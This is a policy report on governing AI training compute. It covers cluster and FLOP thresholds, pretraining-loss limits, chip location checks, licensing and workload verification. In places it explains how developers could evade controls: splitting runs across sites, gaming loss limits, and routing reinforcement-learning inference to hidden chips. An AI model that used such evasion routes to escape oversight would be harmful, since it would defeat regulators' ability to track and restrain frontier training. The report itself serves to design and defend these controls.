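President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had two triggers. One was the training total of 10²⁶ operations, and the other was owning a large cluster, whether or not the owner was training anything. A cluster counted if it was in a single data center, had links of more than 100 Gbit/s between its machines, and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order, which would have required quarterly reports from the companies it covered. The proposal kept the speed threshold but raised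 the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at that limit would need about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. So under the cluster rule, the government could have learned of a machine capable of a reportable run before the run began. Under a threshold on total training operations, it would learn of the run in advance only if the developer announced its plans.

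Suppose a developer has eight data centers with 40,000 H100s each. Each one is below the limit in either number format. Together, in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they can perform

8 × 40,000 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Splitting a training run among eight sites has about the same effect as losing a third of its compute, so this run is equivalent to one of roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site. The order's cluster rule would have covered none of the eight data centers, because it applied to each one separately.

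A regulator could drop the single-data-center requirement and count all sites with links above 100 Gbit/s as one cluster. That would have been enough in 2023. Training a model of 671 billion parameters takes about 940 Gbit/s at each of the eight sites with ordinary data parallelism, but only about 10 Gbit/s with Google's newer method. The same chips could therefore train the same model over links too slow for the sites to count as one cluster.

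Lowering the network speed at which two sites count as one cluster would not fix the definition. Google considers 2 to 5 Gbit/s fairly easy to get from a data center's existing internet connection, and a threshold that low would put nearly every data center in the world in the same cluster. The Commerce Department proposed raising the threshold to 300 Gbit/s, which would make the definition easier to avoid.

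The same problem can arise inside one building. Colossus 2 has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. If its owner divided them into 32 groups with slow links between them, each group would have about 46,000 and fall below the limit. No owner would do this just to avoid a report, because every other job would lose the fast network. But the example shows how much the definition depends on an old assumption about how training works.

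A regulator could instead define a cluster as any set of chips that work on one job. This definition would still apply if training methods improved, but it would be harder to check. An inspector can look up the speed of a network switch, but would have to ask the owner or read the logs to learn which chips were working together.

The draft treaty instead sets its limit about 6,000 times lower than the American one. To match the developer with eight data centers, an evader who stayed within the limit would need 20,000 sites with 16 H100s each, far more than the 96 copies of a model that researchers have tested. A low enough limit can therefore work even when training is spread across sites joined by slow links, but it means inspecting machines owned by small companies and university departments.

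### American practice and Amodei's proposal

The US government's most forceful actions in 2026 depended on neither kind of count. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

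A decision by officials about particular models triggered these steps, so the layout of the chips is irrelevant and there is no numerical threshold to go out of date. But developers can't work out in advance whether their next model will qualify. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The voluntary framework also takes effect around a model's release, so it seems to do little about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

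*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would begin earlier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a speed limit that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

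These elements have different triggers. An Anthropic draft bill that circulated in Congress in October would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The speed limit depends on how much stronger a new model is than the last one. Compute would therefore determine whose models the government examines, but not whether a model is blocked or how the speed limit applies.

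David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects to the first step. He argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and help the large laboratories that can afford to comply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he associates leading frontier models with about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

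Four days after he spoke, Anthropic published a figure that makes this comparison look doubtful.

### How fast a fixed number loses force

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, the company said many of them used "considerably less", and co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, Radar Digital reports.

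A threshold of 10²⁷ operations would therefore have exempted most of the year's Claude models. The existing 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York apparently exempts most of them too. Anthropic would still have duties under California's SB 53 if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, and its largest ones may. But the law's requirements for each new model would not apply to those below the threshold, unless California counted compute that Anthropic left out. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of them.

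An outside estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a rule starts with a threshold T, a model as capable as one that used T at the start needs only

C = T ÷ 6ᵗ

after t years. The amount halves every four and a half months or so and falls tenfold in 15 months. The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with runs of 100 days at 40 percent utilization.

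| Years after the rule begins | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 810 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 140 |

Cluster thresholds become less effective over time in the same way. At this rate, a little over four years after the start, a cluster at the treaty's threshold of 16 H100s could train such a model in 100 days without being linked to any others.

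Some developers may not get the full sixfold gain. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, when the EU's threshold became law, should now need about 1.5 × 10²³. Covenant-72B used three times that amount, yet it only roughly matches the largest Llama 2 model from 2023. Its developers had slow links and limited resources, and one project isn't conclusive, but its scores reflect few of whatever efficiency gains the leading companies have made since 2023.

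*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how many algorithmic improvements may help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In its invented example, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real improvements behave like this, the yearly rate of efficiency improvement overstates how quickly a small developer catches up. The best methods are also often secret until someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them, which delays their spread.

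A fixed threshold loses effectiveness fastest for the companies regulators already know, and probably more slowly for an unknown developer with a few hundred chips, though nobody has measured the difference.

### Three objections to counting training compute

Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold to account for better pretraining. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this isn't enough, because developers now improve models in several ways that a single count of operations can't represent.

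Their first objection is that some operations add much more capability than others. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and could think for longer before it answered. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that more pretraining using the same amount of compute would have changed very little. The guess depends on o1 having been built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

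The second is that rules leave out some of the compute. In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Rules typically count only the small model's training, although most of what it learned came from the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Rules also tend to miss the training of separate reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

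The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but Biden's order did not, so the same model could have had different totals under the two rules. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, an unusually high share.

The third objection is that a model can gain capabilities after training without adding to its count of training operations. A model can do more with a web browser or coding tools than without them. Epoch AI's examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

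The second objection is the easiest to address, at least in principle. A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's, though it would then count the compute of a teacher with twenty students twenty times. The other two are harder because regulators would need to know how much capability an operation adds at each stage, and Epoch AI says researchers don't understand this well, especially when the stages affect each other.

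### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommended compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, not as a precise measure of danger. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A filter has to be easy to apply and available early, and a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler also suggested combining compute with the number of users, to catch models that matter because many people depend on them.

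Epoch AI accepts much of this. It expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing near the top of compute spending, and notes that auditors can check the total and compare it between companies. A filter can still work with many false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model only has to run some tests. But it fails if it misses the models it exists to find, which is the problem with a 10²⁶ threshold after Anthropic's disclosure. A 10²⁵ threshold works better as a filter, but has the drawback Sacks objects to.

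Heim and Koessler see the same dilemma as Ball over how the compute threshold should change with time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the burden on small companies is a reason to raise it. Evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless would be another reason to raise it. So would stronger defenses in society, because a capability that is dangerous this year may be manageable once people have prepared for it.

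Much of the disagreement is about what the rule is for. Supervising the few leading companies requires raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow, while stopping anyone from reaching some dangerous capability requires lowering it as algorithms improve, so one threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Sacks wants the first kind of rule, and the draft treaty is the second kind.

Legal thresholds are also hard to keep current. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, but in California the legislature has to adopt any changes, which a state department will recommend every year from 2027. At a sixfold change per year, a threshold meant to track a fixed capability will be off by a factor of six by the first annual revision.

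Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the disclosure damages compute rules less than it seems to, because what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities take, and they may appear first in the largest models. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the algorithms discovered since then are three times as efficient. Another developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it today. Those figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound, though it gives compute rules a year or two at most if efficiency keeps improving sixfold.

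Some proposals regulate the company instead of limiting single models. Larsen and Dean would cap the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Such a cap doesn't depend on how efficient the algorithms are or how the chips are arranged, but it does require measuring the use of every chip the company owns or rents, including those it uses for ordinary business.

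### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring the model instead of the machines. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for a shared metric based on pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Suppose a test text has n tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

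Pachocki proposes that companies promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He expects new and transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test text (a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero), but says he doesn't know what they will be.

Measuring loss avoids two weaknesses of counting operations. A more efficient algorithm can keep a model under a limit on operations, but it lowers the loss and so brings the model closer to a limit on loss. Loss also doesn't depend on whether the chips were in one hall or on three continents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is "directionally much better than just compute" for the first reason.

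OpenAI's figures may also explain why the company is in a hurry. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's published losses, excluding an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. A drop from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.69 would take more than eight years at the old rate and 14 months at the new one. Other indicators of capability haven't accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

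The formula is hard to compare across companies because it averages over tokens, and each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has an average of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, as long as everyone used the same text.

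Kaplan's objection is more fundamental, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
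| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Test setups varied, so small differences in score mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain by differences in setup. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely.

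Instead of a single limit, he wants three measurements: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check them.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports loss limits but raises further problems with them. A company could cheat by training a model never to write the letter Z, which would give it an infinite loss on ordinary text even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a company changes its training objective for ordinary reasons. Companies would also keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use at full scale, so progress could jump if the limit ended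 or someone broke it. Larsen and colleagues answer that a delay is still worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and that companies could improve a weak standard once they had one.

They also think it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a loss limit would come too late to serve its main purpose, and Kaplan's measurements would be more useful.

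Both approaches need someone to test the model. A company that cooperates can hand it over or let auditors test it on site. If a training run is hidden, an overseer has no model to test and may not know who the developer is. The overseer can then count only chips, electricity and purchases, so a government worried about secret training can't replace compute rules with capability tests, even if compute becomes a very poor guide to capability.

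## Controls built into chips and networks

Even a hidden training run needs chips. Manufacturers could build functions into those chips, or into the network around them, that would let an overseer learn roughly where each chip is, count its operations, or prevent it from running without a license, whichever building it is in. Researchers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some could run on chips that companies already own, while others need designs that nobody has built.

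### How ready the proposals are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated 20 proposals from the research literature. Many need no special hardware, and several have two ratings, one for an easy version and one for a hard version.

| Rating | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; sorting jobs by type on cooperative clouds; rough power monitoring; trade data analysis; inspections; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
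| Near-term, with engineering work | Sorting jobs when customers disguise them; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries; remote checks that use today's secure hardware; limits on cluster size set outside the chips; full controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters; confidential checks of whole workloads; proofs of how a model was trained; FlexHEG; off-switches; remote disabling; licenses that hardware enforces |
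| Speculative | Network limits inside chips; training runs that several governments must approve with cryptographic keys |

The third row contains most of what an international treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop these functions, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had started in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. The ratings summarize other researchers' published work, and Ansari didn't test any of the mechanisms.

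Some methods in the first row work less well when a training run is spread out. For example, software that classifies cloud jobs recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests with ten kinds of model, but its accuracy falls when a customer divides training among several providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their jobs.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

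Location verification is the chip function closest to general use. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip uses a secret key to compute an answer that only it could give, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An owner can delay the response to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick response to a server in the approved country is thus useful evidence of the chip's location. For example, a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland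 China, which is about 2,000 kilometers away. A slow response proves little, because a poor connection may have caused it.

Another 100 kilometers of fiber adds only one millisecond to a signal's round trip, so locating chips by signal timing is less useful near borders and can't show whether two chips share a building. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to enforce a cluster threshold.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that software-only location verification would be feasible and fairly cheap, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. A later IAPS estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* is higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers costing roughly $25,000 each. In 2025, $12.5 million would have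 bought about 400 H100s.

The same article describes a disagreement about how long a working system would take to build. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key the method needs. IAPS thinks a working system could take as little as six months. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

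Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal delay with other ways to track AI chips. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team considered five kinds of method, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, and judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal delay and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement because signal delay has serious limitations.

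Scale-out doesn't weaken location verification, because the server checks each chip separately. The run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the earlier example needs about 290,000 H100s, and an overseer could look for the same number of missing chips whether the developer put them at one site or 40. Location verification is therefore useful for detecting computing capacity, but it can't measure the compute used in a training run because it doesn't track how much each chip computes.

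### Licenses that a chip must renew

A chip could also refuse to work at full speed without permission. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call one such scheme offline licensing. Based on the designs that Ansari describes, a renewal would work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends it to a licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it returns a license that contains the number and the authority's digital signature.
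3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. The random number prevents the owner from using an old license again.
4. The chip adds the new license to its usage allowance, which falls as it works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. In RAND's version it drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

The owner can deliver the license to the chip by any means, so the chip needs no permanent connection. Intel already sells a service, Intel On Demand, that unlocks features of its processors in a similar way.

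Petrie has designed a version with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling some circuits that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks such small blocks may leave too little room for protection against attacks.

Monthly chip licenses are the most direct way to license computation, and counting them would give a rough measure of how much computation a developer uses. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 97,000 monthly licenses, however many sites the developer uses. A developer could still hide the run by dividing it among several companies, and the authority would need another way to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving users.

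Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari suggests adapting these for domestic rules where data center operators cooperate. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them more easily than with a purpose-built meter.

### Limits on how fast chips communicate

The US government has already tried to restrict AI training through the links between chips. Its export rule of October 2022 covered chips that passed two tests at once. The chip's links had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, had to reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and scored

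312 × 16 = 4,992

The export controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and link speed, so Nvidia could make a chip legal to export by slowing its links. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a similarly modified H100. Both kept their full speed for AI calculations. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to work around the slower links.

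In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test, because fast chips with links slowed to pass it were still almost as useful for training large models as the restricted chips. Under the new rule, a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip, whatever its link speed. The department also restricted some slower chips that had high performance for their size, so that buyers couldn't replace one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only 2,368 but had the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second.

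The *fixed set* proposal would go back to limiting the network. A manufacturer would authorize a particular group of chips to exchange data at full speed, but each chip could communicate only slowly with anything outside the group. Someone who collected smuggled chips one at a time couldn't combine them into a powerful machine. One version, which began with a request for comments from the Commerce Department, would limit communication outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second.

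That sounds strict, but it allows a lot of traffic if it applies to each chip. One gigabyte is 8 gigabits, so a group of 256 chips could exchange

256 × 8 = 2,048 gigabits per second

with the outside. In the earlier example, eight groups training a 671-billion-parameter model would each need about 940 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism, and about 10 with low-communication methods. The developer could stay within the limit without changing its methods. Even if the limit applied to the whole group, at 8 gigabits per second, the developer would only have to exchange updates slightly less often.

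The size of the group could matter more than the speed of its connections to outside chips. A group of 16 H100s can hold a model of about 100 billion parameters, by the memory estimate used earlier. A developer who wanted a larger model would have to split it between groups, which takes far more communication than exchanging occasional updates. But groups that small would also hinder ordinary work, including running the largest models for users.

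Ansari rates network limits built into chips as speculative and found no study of what speed limit would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing. Scale-out weakens this control more than any other in this section. Limiting links inside a rack can still slow training, since tensor parallelism depends on them, but engineers can do much to compensate, as they did with the H800. Limits on links between racks or sites would now have to be so low that they would interfere with many other uses.

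### Guarantees in secure hardware

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would combine a meter, a license check and a record of the work. Petrie and colleagues propose placing a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This guarantee processor would monitor every instruction and all data going in and out. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

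Without revealing the model, the guarantee processor could count a run's operations, record which data a developer used, and show that certain operations had not taken place. The design is called flexible because the rules could change after the sale.

FlexHEG could be most useful for metering when a training run spans several owners. In Ball's example of a run divided among four data centers, a guarantee processor could sign the data it sends to another site, along with a count of the operations used to produce that data. The receiving processor could add its own count and pass on the total, and the design is meant to avoid counting the same work twice. The signed record would then cover all four data centers even if their owners never shared information with each other. This only works if every site uses such chips, or if the chips reject unsigned data from outside.

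Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody knows how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

A simpler starting point is *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders check which software is running. According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips didn't yet cover jobs that use many GPUs, though Nvidia had said it would add support for them. Aarne discusses extending the idea to whole data centers in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, and says that much of the technology exists but that nobody has written the precise standards a law or treaty would have to cite.

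### Checking samples of the work

Workload verification can also rely on equipment outside the chips, so it could cover hardware that companies already have. One design comes from the institute behind the draft treaty, in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The company that owns the chips, called the prover, has to convince a verifier:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data that enters and leaves the prover's machines.
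2. The prover keeps the copies, which contain business secrets and customer data. The verifier receives only short fingerprints of them, so the prover can't change a record later without the verifier noticing.
3. The verifier picks some records at random.
4. A separate set of computers that both sides trust repeats those calculations and compares the results with the records.

If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

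1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, so checking a large cluster takes less work, relative to its size, than checking a small one.

Repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same result, because chips can round numbers differently. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which a dishonest prover could use to hide data.

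When a training run uses several sites, each site needs taps, and data could leak through the links between sites. A verifier could require every fingerprint of data leaving one site to match a fingerprint of data arriving at another. A fingerprint without a match would mean that some data had gone to an unmonitored machine. Low-communication training makes this check easier because there is far less traffic to record, but it also makes unmonitored machines more useful to someone trying to cheat.

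*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, develops the recording step and excludes undeclared computers from its scope. Workload verification can therefore support metering and show whether a licensed developer keeps to its conditions, but it can't detect an undeclared site.

A different approach would not require trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores four ways to estimate from outside how busy a GPU is, based on how long calculations take and how its memory behaves. These estimates could reveal that chips their owner had declared idle were in use, but not what they were being used for.

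### The dispute over inference-only verification

Inference-only verification means proving that chips are used only to run finished models, which is called *inference*. In late 2026, people working on verification disagreed about whether to concentrate on this approach. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in it, and it could support a verified pause in training. A plan called AI 2040 would start with inference-only verification and verify training later.

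The technical case is strong because inference needs so little communication between racks. A rack that wrote a million tokens per second would send out only about 32 megabits per second. Suppose an overseer limited each rack to 100 megabits per second. Customers would notice nothing, but sending a 671-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per number would take

(671 × 10⁹ × 4 bits) ÷ (100 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 7.5 hours

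Low-communication training could in principle work even under these network limits, if the racks exchanged updates rarely enough. But if the overseer also erased each rack's memory every few minutes and reloaded an approved model, the rack would be erased before it had received all of the new version. Such network limits become practical only once companies may serve users but not train models.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes measures of this kind, including wiping memory every few minutes and repeating enough calculations that less than 0.01 percent of a cluster's output could carry hidden data. It estimates that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI greatly accelerated the research.

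Prototypes are still far from erasing a whole rack quickly and completely. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains that this is difficult because the wiping software itself has to stay in memory, and all other storage has to be erased at the same moment, or someone could move the data from one part to another. In an early test, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

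*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that verification tools aren't ready to deploy. If governments agreed now to stop AI training, they would probably have to close their data centers and check compliance through inspections and satellite images. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted uses.

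Lui doesn't want to abandon inference-only verification, but warns against relying on it almost entirely. Verifying training is harder, but it would let an agreement permit some training. This matters for the proposals now under discussion in the United States. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Larsen and Dean would let companies keep training with a smaller share of their compute, so neither plan could work with a check that can verify only inference.

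Proof that a chip ran an approved model also doesn't show how someone used the outputs. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, and it took four-fifths of the compute in INTELLECT-2. A monitored data center could generate these attempts with an approved model while hidden chips elsewhere used them to train a new one.

Others doubt that governments need new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with access to their code, messages and records of computer use. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* suggests a jointly run data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each GPU together. These methods would be intrusive, but governments could use them without waiting for better prototypes.

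*Beyond Training*, a companion to Ansari's hardware study, supports some of this caution. It examines 20 controls on inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

US lawmakers are closest to requiring location checks. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to add a security mechanism to advanced chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills being considered for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

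The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 doesn't require signal delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, which owners might anticipate. The text also sets later deadlines than the original bill. The department would have a year, rather than 180 days, to require basic mechanisms. It would have two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in that form in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2030.

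The basic step can probably be done in a year. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar presents a list of possible checks that IAPS thinks the government could have in place in about that time.

Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked for confirmation.

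Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, using the chip's confidential computing functions. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it would do little to stop a buyer who meant to smuggle the chips.

That may be changing for some buyers. Nvidia announced broader export control programs on November 30, 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Two days later, Radar Digital reported that tracking would become mandatory for certain foreign customers (*Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls*, 2026). On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman,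 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. That would move American law from requiring checks on where chips are to regulating whether they may run. The Chip Security Act covers only exports, so it would not affect an American developer that split a training run among American data centers.

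### Objections and replies

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location means little without context. The first point is weak, because an occasional signal test is much simpler than real-time tracking and CSET found it workable. The second point is correct. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. This is why the Commerce Department, in its November rule, considers who uses a data center as well as where it is.

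Buyers may also worry about surveillance. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says signal tests protect privacy. That is reasonable for a test that reveals only a chip's identity and rough distance, but less reassuring for mechanisms that inspect workloads. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the loss of privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail, and suggests that secure hardware could enforce rules without anyone reading users' conversations. Ansari is less hopeful and considers perfect privacy incompatible with perfect verification.

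For exporters, the risk of losing customers matters far more than the cost of the servers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology. CAIS Action Fund expects the controls to help exporters, since a government that could verify where chips went might approve more exports. Both could be right, but about different mechanisms. A location check is a mild condition of sale, but few governments would want their data centers to depend on chips that Washington could switch off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that switching off chips should require approval from all or most of a defined group of governments, though nobody has designed that arrangement in detail.

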